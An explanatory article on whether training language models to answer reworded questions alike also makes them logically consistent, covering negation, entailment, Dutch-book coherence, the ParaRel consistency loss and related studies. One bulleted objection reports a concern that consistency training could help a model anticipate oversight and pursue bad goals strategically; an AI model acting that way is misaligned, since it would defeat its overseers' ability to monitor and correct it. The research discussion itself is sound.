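# Whether training language models to be consistent across paraphrases also makes them logically consistent

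## What are paraphrase consistency and logical consistency?

Paraphrase consistency means that a language model gives the same answer to questions that differ in wording but not in meaning. Logical consistency means that its answers to different questions can all be true together. A logically consistent model does not affirm both a statement and its negation, or affirm a statement and deny what follows from it. Developers can train for paraphrase consistency fairly directly, by giving a model reworded questions and penalizing differences between its answers. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether this training also makes the model logically consistent.

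Studies in this area often use two types of model. Masked models, the best known being Google's BERT (2018), learn by predicting hidden words in sentences. They do not converse, so to get a fact from BERT, a researcher writes a sentence with a blank and takes the word the model ranks first. Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text one piece at a time, so they can also answer yes or no, or state a probability.

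### One fact, four queries

Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman, was born in Amsterdam. If a model completes the first sentence below with "Amsterdam", its other answers must agree with that one for the model to be consistent.

| Query | Relation to the first query | What a consistent model must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adriaan Pauw was born in ___. | the original | (Amsterdam) |
| Adriaan Pauw is native to ___. | paraphrase | Amsterdam again |
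| Adriaan Pauw was not born in ___. | negation | anything but Amsterdam |
| True or false: Adriaan Pauw was born in the Netherlands. | entailed claim | true |

A model can be consistent even if its first answer is wrong. For example, a model that gives Paris as Pauw's birthplace can be consistent if it still gives Paris when the question is reworded and places the birth in France. The entailment in the last row also depends on the premise that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, so a model that rejected this premise could reject the entailed claim without contradicting itself.

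Real models have failed well before the last row. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave BERT-large, the larger of BERT's two standard versions, three wordings of a statement about Pauw's birthplace. It completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, "is native to" with Madagascar and "is a ___-born person" with Luxembourg. Under their definition, two different cities contradict each other as birthplaces, but a city and its country do not, so "the Netherlands" would not have contradicted "Amsterdam".

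### The definitions

A model is paraphrase consistent if it gives equivalent answers to prompts that mean the same thing. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition. Requiring identical answers would be too strict for generative models, since "Amsterdam" and "in the city of Amsterdam" are the same answer.

Negation consistency requires that f(x) ≠ f(¬x), where f(x) is the model's answer to x and ¬x is the negation of x. A model that answers "true" to "Pauw was born in Amsterdam" has to answer "false" to "Pauw was not born in Amsterdam". The rule applies only when negating the input changes the correct answer. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a benchmark for several kinds of consistency, gives the example of a news item about a footballer signing a new contract. If the task is to name the item's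 topic, the right label is "sports" whether he signed or not.

Entailment consistency applies to two statements, A and B, where B follows from A. It requires that if f(A) = true, then f(B) = true. When the model gives probabilities instead of verdicts, it requires that p(A) ≤ p(B). *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) calls this rule monotonicity. A model breaks the rule if it gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that Pauw was born in Amsterdam and 0.6 to the claim that he was born in the Netherlands.

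Symmetry means that swapping two inputs doesn't change the answer, so f(x, y) = f(y, x). For example, "Were Pauw and Rembrandt born in the same city?" and "Were Rembrandt and Pauw born in the same city?" should get the same answer. Whether symmetry should hold also depends on the task. Contradiction is symmetric, but entailment is not necessarily, since being born in Amsterdam entails being born in the Netherlands but not the reverse.

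Transitivity means that if X entails Y and Y entails Z, then X entails Z. Birth in Amsterdam entails birth in the Netherlands, which entails birth in Europe, so a consistent model that predicts both of these entailments also predicts that birth in Amsterdam entails birth in Europe. Jang and colleagues also use versions with contradiction, such as the rule that if X entails Y and Y contradicts Z, then X contradicts Z. Birth in Amsterdam contradicts birth in France, for example, because it entails birth in the Netherlands.

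Papers use these terms inconsistently. Elazar and colleagues call paraphrase consistency simply "consistency", while Jang and colleagues call it "semantic consistency" and classify it separately from the logical kinds. Yet *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2023) lists it among the properties of logically consistent behavior. Chen and colleagues first describe self-consistency as the requirement that no two statements by a system contradict each other, but then formalize only the much narrower requirement about equivalent prompts. A paper's claim about "consistency" is therefore hard to interpret without checking which property was measured.

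### Invariance and equivariance

Paraphrase and negation call for opposite reactions to a change of wording, and mathematics has a compact way of writing the difference. Let g be some change to the input. A model is invariant under g if

f(g(x)) = f(x),

that is, if the output stays the same. It is equivariant under g if

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),

where g′ is a prescribed change to the output. If g rewords a question, the model should be invariant. If g inserts "not" into a true-or-false statement, the model should be equivariant, and g′ swaps "true" and "false". Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort many training goals for language models in this way. They put robustness to paraphrase among the invariances. Factual consistency, under which contradictory statements must get contradictory verdicts, goes among the equivariances.

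When a model answers with a probability, replacing a claim with its exact opposite should change the answer from p to 1 − p. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) study simulations in which a model reads a claim, its own earlier probability for that claim and the probabilities of its neighbors in a network, and then reports a new probability. Their transformation T replaces the claim with its exact opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. A request s and its transformed version T(s) contain the same information, so the model's new probability F should satisfy F(T(s)) = 1 − F(s) for every s.

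Some logical relations don't fit the equivariance formula neatly. "Pauw was not born in ___" rules out one answer but leaves thousands open, so no single g′ gives the correct output. Entailment is also a problem because it holds in only one direction. If a model says it is false that Pauw was born in Amsterdam, the claim that Pauw was born in the Netherlands could still be true or false, because Pauw might have been born in Leiden. Pres and colleagues have a looser scheme that also covers these cases. It uses a relation R between inputs and a relation S between outputs. A set of answers scores 0 if S holds between the outputs whenever R holds between their inputs, and −1 otherwise.

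### How researchers score consistency

The usual score for consistency across paraphrases is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of wordings on which the model gives the same answer. A fact with n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. BERT-large gave a different answer for each of Pauw's three wordings, so none of the three pairs agree and it scores zero. For the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss, a car, the same model filled in Nissan for one wording and Renault for two others. One of the three pairs agrees, so the model scores one third, even though Renault is wrong. Elazar and colleagues computed this score over ParaRel, their collection of reworded fill-in sentences.

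For negation, researchers count the share of negated inputs on which the model wrongly keeps its answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, did this early on for BERT and other models by inserting words such as "not" into tens of thousands of fill-in sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". It also named Moscow both as the city where a certain Anatoly Alexine was born and as the city where he was not born. Over all the birthplace sentences, BERT-large kept its top answer in only 20 percent of cases, but its full ranking of candidate words hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the plain and the negated sentences. Although predicting hidden words had not taught BERT negation, it could learn negation from labeled examples. After such training in a side experiment with an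 artificial set of facts, it sorted unseen sentences into true and false without error.

Much newer generative models also do poorly by the same measure. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that eight models had answered correctly and negated them. The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, for example by replying "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna did so about half the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 percent of the time. People seldom ask such questions, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models mishandle negation in everyday use.

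Yoon and colleagues had a good reason to keep only the questions that the models had first answered correctly. Jang and Lukasiewicz explain it with a task in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. In their example, one sentence says that officers delivered some pizzas and soft drinks, and the other says much the same of the police. The negated version says that the police did not deliver them. If the model wrongly judged the original pair to be different, then answering "different" again for the negated pair is correct, but a naive count would treat it as a failure to react to "not". On this task, the May 2023 version of ChatGPT had a negation inconsistency of 26 percent by the naive count and 7 percent after correcting for this.

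Symmetry scores work like paraphrase scores, except that the inputs are swapped instead of reworded. For transitivity, Jang and colleagues take only the cases where the model got both premises right and count how often it gets the conclusion wrong.

When a model gives probabilities, the natural test is whether p(A) + p(not A) = 1. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that judges whether a claim has support, and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "supported" and 0.6 to "not supported". The sum is 1.3, so the violation is |1.3 − 1| = 0.3. They average these absolute violations over many pairs. One can also average the signed differences to show whether a model leans toward "yes" or "no", but errors in opposite directions cancel out.

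The method used to obtain the probabilities affects the result considerably. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. When they took the probability that the model attached to "yes" as the first word of its reply, the sums fell short of one by 0.26 on average. When they had the model write its probabilities as numbers, the sums exceeded one by 0.05. A score therefore depends on both the model and the method of questioning. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement obeyed the rule almost perfectly.

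### Consistency is not accuracy

A model can get a perfect consistency score without being accurate. Elazar and colleagues include a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, regardless of the subject, and it is 100 percent consistent but only 23 percent accurate. Imel and Qi point out that a model that always reports a probability of 0.5 passes the complement test for every claim.

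A model can also be fairly accurate but logically inconsistent. Jang and colleagues imagine ten true statements and their ten false negations. A model judges eight in each set correctly, so its accuracy is 80 percent on both. But if its two mistakes among the negations fall on different items from its two mistakes among the originals, it gives a statement and its negation the same verdict in four of the ten pairs, an inconsistency of 40 percent.

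How closely accuracy and paraphrase consistency correlate depends on the material. Elazar and colleagues found strong correlations in their masked models, from 0.67 to 0.82. But *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites work from 2023 that found little or no correlation on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that when researchers tested two families of frontier models on financial questions, 60 percent of incorrect answers were highly stable across variations of the input. Over three quarters of those stable answers were identical in every variant.

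The difference between paraphrase consistency and logical consistency matters most when nobody can check the answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing whether a model's answers break logical rules in such cases, since a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if no human can tell which. They found that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records moved back and forth over the years, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record. Rewording a question is among the easiest such checks to run, and developers can train a model to pass it. An overseer may then take steady answers as a sign that the model has a coherent set of beliefs. If the training has taught the model only to disregard wording, that inference fails, and the model still contradicts itself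 when asked about a statement's negation or consequences.

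## Does consistency across paraphrases imply logical consistency?

Consistency across paraphrases does not logically imply logical consistency. A model can answer every rewording of every question identically and still contradict itself, because paraphrase consistency compares only questions with the same meaning, while negation and entailment relate questions with different meanings. The reverse does hold, since a model that obeys all the rules of probability must also answer rewordings alike. Training for paraphrase consistency could still improve logical consistency in practice, and there are plausible arguments for and against this.

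### An invariant model that contradicts itself

Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Claim | Reworded claim | Probability for both |
|---|---|---|
| Rome is the capital of Italy. | Italy's capital is Rome. | 0.9 |
| Rome is not the capital of Italy. | Italy's capital is not Rome. | 0.8 |
| Rome is in Italy. | Rome lies in Italy. | 0.6 |

A model can be consistent across paraphrases and still be logically inconsistent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to every paraphrase of "Rome is the capital of Italy", 0.8 to every paraphrase of its negation, and 0.6 to every paraphrase of "Rome is in Italy". The first two probabilities add up to 1.7 instead of 1. The third should be at least 0.9, because a country's capital lies in that country.

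Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a betting argument to define the size of these errors precisely. They treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. The probabilities are coherent if some single probability distribution could produce them all. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this holds exactly when no trader can make a guaranteed profit at those prices. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book.

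A trader can sell the Rome model one ticket on the first claim and one on its negation for a total of 1.7. Exactly one of them pays out, so the trader keeps 0.7. The trader can also sell "Rome is the capital of Italy" for 0.9 and buy "Rome is in Italy" for 0.6. The bought ticket pays out whenever the sold one does, so the trader keeps at least 0.3. The trader earns nothing by buying one wording of a claim and selling another, because the prices are equal.

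Andrews and Sarkar score incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is 0.35 here. This score also equals the distance to the closest coherent probabilities, which are 0.55 for the first claim, 0.45 for its negation and 0.6 for the third claim. The first two each have to change by 0.35, and the third stays the same.

### Why the implication runs only one way

Two equivalent sentences entail each other. By the entailment rule, each must be at least as probable as the other, so their probabilities must be equal. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) links unequal probabilities for equivalent sentences to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. It reports that ChatGPT was vulnerable to them because it failed to recognize some equivalences.

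This direction holds only if the model obeys the rules of probability across all wordings together. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a model that learns from two authors who disagree about a claim and write in different styles. A model that predicts their text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first author's style and 0.3 in the second's. Within each style, the probabilities of the claim and its negation add up to one, so a test that used only one style would find no fault. But the claim in the first style (0.7) and its negation in the second (also 0.7) add up to 1.4. The paper's definition of coherence therefore requires that a claim have the same probability in every wording and that some probability distribution fit all the probabilities the model gives.

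A model that is consistent across paraphrases gives the same answer however a proposition is worded, but its answers to different propositions can still contradict each other. For example, it could assign a probability of 0.7 to both a proposition and its negation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* treats the rules for paraphrase, negation and entailment as separate conditions.

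If a model judges whether Rome is the capital of Italy, whether Rome is not the capital of Italy, and whether Rome is in Italy, there are eight possible patterns of verdicts. All eight are paraphrase consistent, because none of the claims paraphrases another, but only three are logically consistent. If the model accepts that Rome is the capital, it must reject the negation and accept that Rome is in Italy. If it denies that Rome is the capital, it must accept the negation, but it may accept or reject that Rome is in Italy.

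In the extreme case, a model that answers "true" to everything is perfectly consistent across paraphrases but contradicts itself on every negation. A model that assigns everything a probability of 0.5 passes the complement test, but it breaks the rule that the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Useless constant answers like these satisfy a training penalty that only targets disagreement between paraphrases, which is why *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a term that rewards correct answers.

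### Narrow and wide sets of paraphrases

How much logical consistency follows from paraphrase consistency depends partly on what counts as a paraphrase. The term can be limited to sentences that differ from the original only in synonyms and grammar, or it can cover any logically equivalent sentence, including some that involve negation or reversed relations.

| Rewording | Example | What equal answers guarantee | What they leave open |
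|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or grammar | "He died in Rome" / "He passed away in Rome" | one answer per claim | every relation to other claims |
| Double negation | "Rome is the capital" / "It is false that Rome is not the capital" | two negations cancel out | the answer to a single negation |
| Contrapositive | "If she is in Rome, she is in Italy" / "If she is not in Italy, she is not in Rome" | one answer for both forms of the rule | whether the model applies the rule |
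| Converse relation | "Anna is the parent of Ben" / "Ben is the child of Anna" | the answer survives a change of viewpoint | whether the model also accepts "Ben is the parent of Anna" |
| Antonym | "The king is not alive" / "The king is dead" | the negated word matches its opposite | whether the model also accepts "The king is alive" |

Consistency under double negation seems to come closest to teaching negation, but a model can achieve it by ignoring "not". Suppose a model finds the probability of a negated claim by applying some function n to the probability p of the original. Consistency under double negation requires n(n(p)) = p. The correct function, n(p) = 1 − p, satisfies this, but so does n(p) = p, which leaves the probability unchanged however many times "not" appears.

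A model can also agree on a rule and its contrapositive without being logically consistent. Suppose it gives 0.95 to both forms of the rule about Rome and 0.9 to "She is in Rome". By a bound that Dragonevskiy takes from the philosopher Ernest Adams, a conclusion's uncertainty should not exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The model should then give "She is in Italy" at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85, but it could give 0.6 and still answer both forms of the rule equally. It is also doubtful that contrapositives are paraphrases. The two forms are equivalent when "if A then B" is false only in the case where A is true and B is false. If the sentence instead expresses the probability of B given A, the two forms can have different probabilities.

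When a relation is its own converse, consistency across paraphrases includes one logical property, symmetry. For example, "France has diplomatic relations with Japan" means the same with the countries swapped, so a model that treats the two sentences as paraphrases satisfies symmetry for that relation. Antonyms add less, because negating a word's antonym gives a paraphrase only when the two are exact opposites. "Not hot", for instance, does not mean "cold".

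Even an entailment can be written as an equivalence. "Rome is the capital of Italy" is equivalent to "Rome is the capital of Italy and is in Italy", so a very broad set of paraphrases could include this pair. But a model could assign both sentences a probability of 0.9 and still assign "Rome is in Italy" 0.6, unless it also followed the rule that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. That rule relates claims with different meanings, so no set of paraphrases can supply it.

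Researchers have mostly used narrow sets of paraphrases. When Elazar and colleagues classified 100 pairs from ParaRel, 41 involved synonyms, 16 involved changes to function words such as "is" and "who", and ten involved converse relations. They had no category for negation. They trained on only three relations: a work's original language, the network that first broadcast it, and what something is named after. None of these is symmetric, so the training did not cover symmetry either. They also accepted "quasi-paraphrases", which need not be strictly equivalent, such as "is developed by" and "was developed by". Penalizing different answers to such pairs can push a model to give the same answer even when different answers would be logically consistent.

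### How much contradiction is only instability?

Making a model's answers steadier can reduce contradictions without improving its logic. Imel and Qi give an example with two separate probability reports, one for a claim and one for its exact opposite, each equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Both reports average 0.5, so the averages add up to the required total of 1, but the sum of an individual pair is off by 0.3 on average. If training replaced the varying reports with their averages, this error would disappear. The example concerns random variation between repeated answers, but the arithmetic is the same for variation between wordings. However, training may not produce the average, and averaging would not help a model like the one in the Rome example, whose answers don't vary.

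Measurements suggest that real models have both problems. In Imel and Qi's main test, on three small open models, the complement gap was two to ten times as large as the change caused by a paraphrase. Averaging a model's answers to two wordings would therefore leave at least half of the gap.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) separated instability across wordings from lasting incoherence in seven newer models. The models read short records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and estimated the probability of an event. In separate queries, they estimated the probabilities of an unstated factor, such as whether the source was careful, and of the event given each possibility. Combining these estimates should reproduce the direct one. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to measure how much of the discrepancy persisted across all three.

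GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent. They were about equally sensitive to wording. But GLM's lasting discrepancy was only 0.11, not clearly different from zero, while Gemini's was 0.28. Training that removed only the variation between wordings would fix most of GLM's incoherence but leave Gemini's lasting discrepancy intact. This comparison is rough because the sample was small and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, but Potash detected lasting incoherence in four of the seven models.

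### Why training might transfer anyway

The formal argument shows that a paraphrase-consistent model can be logically inconsistent, but not that paraphrase training tends to produce such models. This training changes the model's weights, which could also affect its answers to other questions.

The main reason to hope that training for consistency across paraphrases also improves logical consistency is the shared-representation hypothesis. BERT-large gave Pauw a different birthplace for each wording, as if it had stored a separate association for each. Training could adjust these associations separately until they agreed, or it could make the model use a single internal representation of Pauw's birthplace for both wordings. In the second case, the model might also use that representation to answer questions about the fact's negation or consequences, making those answers more consistent too.

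Transfer to untrained questions requires more than a shared representation. The model must already be able to use that representation correctly, and must do so when answering those questions. A clear representation that Pauw was born in Amsterdam doesn't help if the model completes "Pauw was not born in" by copying the city from it. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) found that in six models, an internal direction that tracks sameness of meaning also ranks entailment above contradiction, which bears on whether models represent meaning in a way that could support transfer.

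Pres and colleagues have a similar but broader hope that a model's factual answers will rest on an internally consistent "world state", so that learning a fact changes every answer that the fact entails or contradicts. They also suggest that training for consistency may generalize beyond the relations it covers, and compare it to instruction tuning, in which a model trained on examples of instructions and good responses learns to follow other kinds of instructions too.

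The analogy with instruction tuning gives only limited support to training on paraphrases alone. Pres and colleagues propose a general form of consistency training that covers many possible relations between questions, including contradiction. Training on paraphrases alone is more like instruction tuning with a single type of instruction.

They consider several objections to their proposal:

- Consistency training may only move the difficulty to specifying which answers should agree. They reply that it is easier to judge whether two answers are consistent than to produce consistent answers, and that models can do much of the judging.
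- A model may avoid contradiction by giving unhelpfully cautious answers. They would combine consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limit how far the model can move from its earlier behavior.
- Consistency may make a model too rigid for tasks that need sensitivity to context. They regard this as an open empirical question.
- Methods that build structure into models by hand have often lost out to larger models and more data. They answer that their method constrains behavior and leaves the architecture alone.
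- Strong pressure for consistency could encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it to anticipate oversight and pursue bad goals strategically. They call for tests of such behavior, but expect consistent models to be easier to oversee overall.

None of these objections are about whether training on one relation improves consistency on another. On that question, Pres and colleagues offer the analogy with instruction tuning but no experiment.

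Training for consistency across paraphrases could also improve logical consistency by making answers more accurate. True answers cannot contradict each other, so any training that makes more answers correct should also remove some contradictions. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Rewarding only agreement across paraphrases made these systems more accurate on a set of trivia questions and more consistent on a dataset outside the training. However, this improvement was still in consistency between paraphrases and did not extend to negation or entailment.

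### Why it might not

The case against transfer is that the training penalty only compares a model's answers to different wordings of the same question and doesn't include negated or entailed questions. The Rome model's penalty is already zero, so this training would leave all three of its probabilities unchanged. Any improvement in another model's logical consistency would be a side effect.

Training for consistency across paraphrases can also have harmful side effects. The easiest way to make a model's answers agree may be to make it less sensitive to small differences in wording. If that also made it less sensitive to words like "not", the model would become less consistent under negation even as it became more consistent across paraphrases.

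*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* provides some indirect evidence that gains in consistency can be narrow. It describes a system that asks a forecasting model several related questions and then adjusts the forecasts to remove opportunities for guaranteed profit. The adjustments improved consistency on the rules the system used but not on other rules. This is only weak evidence against transfer from training, because the system corrected the model's outputs without changing its internal representations.

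### What each view predicts

Suppose developers train a model to be consistent only across paraphrases, and train a control model on the same sentences without the consistency penalty. If the training builds shared representations that other questions use, consistency on negation and entailment should improve more than in the control. The improvement should be largest for the facts on which paraphrase consistency improved most. It should also remain after averaging answers over wordings, because it would reflect stronger logical connections between answers as well as less variation with wording.

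If the training teaches only insensitivity to wording, the lasting part of the incoherence should stay the same, even if steadier answers reduce the total. Consistency under negation might get worse. For entailment, suppose a model says under every wording that Pauw was born in Madagascar and rejects the claim that he was born in the Netherlands, and training then changes its answer to Amsterdam. Under the shared-representation hypothesis, the model should start to accept the claim about the Netherlands without being trained on it. Otherwise, it will probably keep rejecting that claim while answering Amsterdam under every wording.

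Dragonevskiy makes an intermediate prediction based on how many claims a rule connects. Paraphrase and negation rules each connect two claims, while conjunction and transitivity connect three. Training against violations of the two-claim rules should improve consistency on new examples of those rules but not on the three-claim rules. Because this training includes negation, the prediction does not imply that training on paraphrases alone would improve consistency under negation.

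## How are models trained to answer alike under rephrasing?

To make a model answer alike under rephrasing, developers usually penalize it for answering different wordings of a question differently or train it on many wordings with the same correct answer. Both methods usually make answers more consistent across wordings, but the gains are often modest and don't always carry over to new kinds of tasks. Researchers developing these methods have mostly not tested whether their models also contradict themselves less.

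### The ParaRel sentences

The best-known penalty of this kind comes from Elazar and colleagues. They needed many facts, each worded in several ways, and took the facts from T-REx, a dataset that matches facts to the Wikipedia passages that state them. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Seinfeld*, "originally aired on" and NBC.

The wordings come from ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "[X] originally aired on [Y]" and "[X] premiered on [Y]" are two patterns for the same relation. Its creators started with patterns from two earlier collections, removed incorrect paraphrases, searched Wikipedia for other ways of stating the same facts, and wrote more patterns themselves. To check the result, they asked graduate students whether pairs of filled-in patterns meant the same thing. The students said yes for 95.5 percent of the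 intended paraphrases and no for 98.3 percent of the pairs that mixed different relations.

To query a model, Elazar and colleagues put a subject in place of X and a blank in place of Y. They had the model choose only from answers that fit the relation, such as places of birth, instead of from its whole vocabulary. They measured consistency on the 31 relations for which each subject has a single correct object. BERT-large gave matching answers for 61.1 percent of the pairs of wordings. The rate ranged from 92 percent for "capital of" to 44 percent for "owned by". The model was more consistent on facts it got right under at least one wording (65 percent) than on facts it never got right (48 percent).

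### The consistency loss

The goal is for a model to give the same top answer under every wording. Training changes the model's weights in many tiny steps, each meant to slightly reduce a penalty. A tiny step usually leaves the top answer unchanged, so a penalty based only on top answers wouldn't indicate how to change the weights. Elazar and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities the model gives to all the candidate answers under different wordings.

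Let Qₙ and Qₘ be these probabilities under wordings n and m. The penalty for the pair is

D(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + D(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i)),

where the sum runs over the candidate answers i. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. D(P ‖ Q) usually differs from D(Q ‖ P), and adding the two treats both wordings equally.

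Suppose NBC and ABC are the only candidates. For "Seinfeld originally aired on ___", a model gives NBC a probability of 0.8 and ABC 0.2. For "Seinfeld premiered on ___", it gives NBC 0.4 and ABC 0.6. Then

D(Q₁ ‖ Q₂) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.335,

D(Q₂ ‖ Q₁) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.382,

and the penalty is about 0.717. If training changed the second pair of probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, NBC would be the top answer under both wordings and the penalty would fall to 0.196. It would reach zero only when the probabilities were identical. It would also be zero if the model gave ABC a probability of 0.9 under both wordings, because the penalty ignores which answer is correct.

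The full consistency loss, L_c, adds up the penalties for all pairs of wordings. A relation with eight patterns has 28 pairs. To preserve the model's other abilities, Elazar and colleagues combined this loss with BERT's original task of predicting hidden words, which they applied to sentences made from the same patterns. The total is

L = λL_c + L_MLM,

where L_MLM is the loss on the hidden-word task and λ sets the weight of the consistency loss.

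### Results on unseen relations

Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, on three relations. They used three others to choose the best version of the model and tested it on the remaining 25. They also removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives average percentages over the 25 test relations.

| Model | Paraphrase consistency | Accuracy | Correct under every wording |
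|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base before this training | 58.2 | 45.6 | 27.3 |
| Full method | 64.0 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Without the consistency loss | 60.9 | 46.9 | 30.9 |
| With the loss applied to the whole vocabulary | 62.0 | 46.5 | 31.1 |
| Without the hidden-word task | 80.8 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Always the relation's most common answer | 100.0 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The full method raised consistency by 5.8 points on relations not covered in training, so the model had learned more than how to match its answers for particular sentences. Accuracy also rose slightly, and both gains were statistically significant.

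The version without the consistency loss is a form of paraphrase augmentation, because the model still trains on the reworded sentences but without a penalty for disagreement. It gained 2.7 points, almost half of the total improvement, so the penalty itself added only about three points.

The improvement did not carry over to a different task. Elazar and colleagues trained the more consistent model on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and then tested it on reworded SQuAD questions, where it did about as well as ordinary BERT. SQuAD is a demanding test of transfer because a model finds its answers in the passage and relies less on memorized facts.

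### Collapse to constant answers

Without the hidden-word task, consistency rose to 80.8 percent but accuracy fell to 16.9 percent. Always giving the relation's most common answer would have been more accurate.

The consistency loss allows this because a model can satisfy it with constant answers. The averages don't show whether the model gave only constant answers, but it had clearly lost much of its ability to recall the right object for each subject. Elazar and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model learned earlier. The hidden-word task counteracts this by rewarding the model for filling the blanks correctly.

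### What ParaRel leaves out

ParaRel has no negated patterns, so neither the training nor the test includes a sentence like "Seinfeld did not premiere on ___". A model could score perfectly and still fill in that blank with "NBC". Elazar and colleagues name negation as a further kind of consistency that they did not study.

The blank also always stands for the object. A model has to name the network that first broadcast *Seinfeld*, but never a program that NBC first broadcast, because two different programs could both be correct and would not show an inconsistency. As a result, the training covers each fact in only one direction.

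The loss also compares only wordings of the same relation. ParaRel treats a place's capital and the place a city is capital of as separate relations. The loss would therefore not penalize a model that, under every wording, named Rome as Italy's capital and France as the place whose capital is Rome. Elazar and colleagues did not test their trained model for such contradictions, but others have since tested whether a model trained with this loss follows several logical rules.

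### Training on reworded questions

Newer studies use generative models, which can reason about a paraphrase as well as answer it. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to check their own answers. Each training example pairs a multiple-choice question with a paraphrase. Choi instructed the models to restate the question, write their own paraphrase, and verify that they would choose the same option for both.

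Choi wanted questions whose wording affected whether Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. Two larger models each reworded questions about general knowledge and mathematics, which gave three wordings of each question, including the original. Choi then put each wording to Llama eight times, with the options in different orders, and kept the questions that Llama answered correctly all eight times for only one or two of the three wordings.

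Choi measured inconsistency by how much a model's accuracy varied between wordings of the same question. On general knowledge, the average standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.16 for Llama, from 0.16 to 0.14 for a Mistral model, and only from 0.139 to 0.132 for a Qwen model. All three also became more accurate. In mathematics, only Qwen improved in both consistency and accuracy. Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8 to 68.5 percent. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.4 to 40.5 percent, but it became less consistent.

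Llama's gains are hard to interpret because the dataset contained only questions on which its performance had varied, so almost any retraining that changed its pattern of errors might have made it look more consistent. The test questions were new to the models but came from the same dataset, and Choi did not test negation or entailment.

Another approach is to train on paraphrases that are especially difficult for models. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write such paraphrases. The small model gets no reward unless a judge model classifies its paraphrase as keeping the question's meaning. The reward is larger if the paraphrase differs from others in the same batch, and if it causes another model to fail on a question that this other model had answered correctly in its original form.

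These paraphrases also caused errors in much larger models than the one used in training. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on paraphrases of questions it had answered correctly in SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5 got 10 percent of the questions wrong when given one paraphrase of each, and it missed at least one of five paraphrases for 26 percent.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases of SimpleQuestions. The share of questions it answered correctly under every test paraphrase rose from 6.1 to 16.9 percent. On PopQA, a factual dataset not used in training, the share rose from 3.8 to 8.1 percent. The gains were similar when three other models wrote the test paraphrases, so Qwen had not simply adapted to one model's style of paraphrasing.

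Qwen could not have achieved this improvement by giving the same answer to every question, because the score counts only correct answers. But the share of SimpleQuestions that Qwen got right under at least one paraphrase fell from 38.3 to 35.4 percent. The training seems mainly to have made Qwen more reliable on facts that it could already sometimes recall. Yu and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one, which doesn't show whether training on difficult paraphrases works better than training on ordinary ones. They also did not test whether Qwen's answers to different questions are logically consistent with each other.

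### Rewarding similar responses

Reinforcement learning can train for consistency without correct answers. One common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Yu and colleagues also used to train their paraphrase writer. The model produces a group of responses, and a formula gives each a reward. The advantage of response k is

Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean(R)) / sd(R),

where Rₖ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on how far the model can move from its original behavior helps to prevent degenerate answers.

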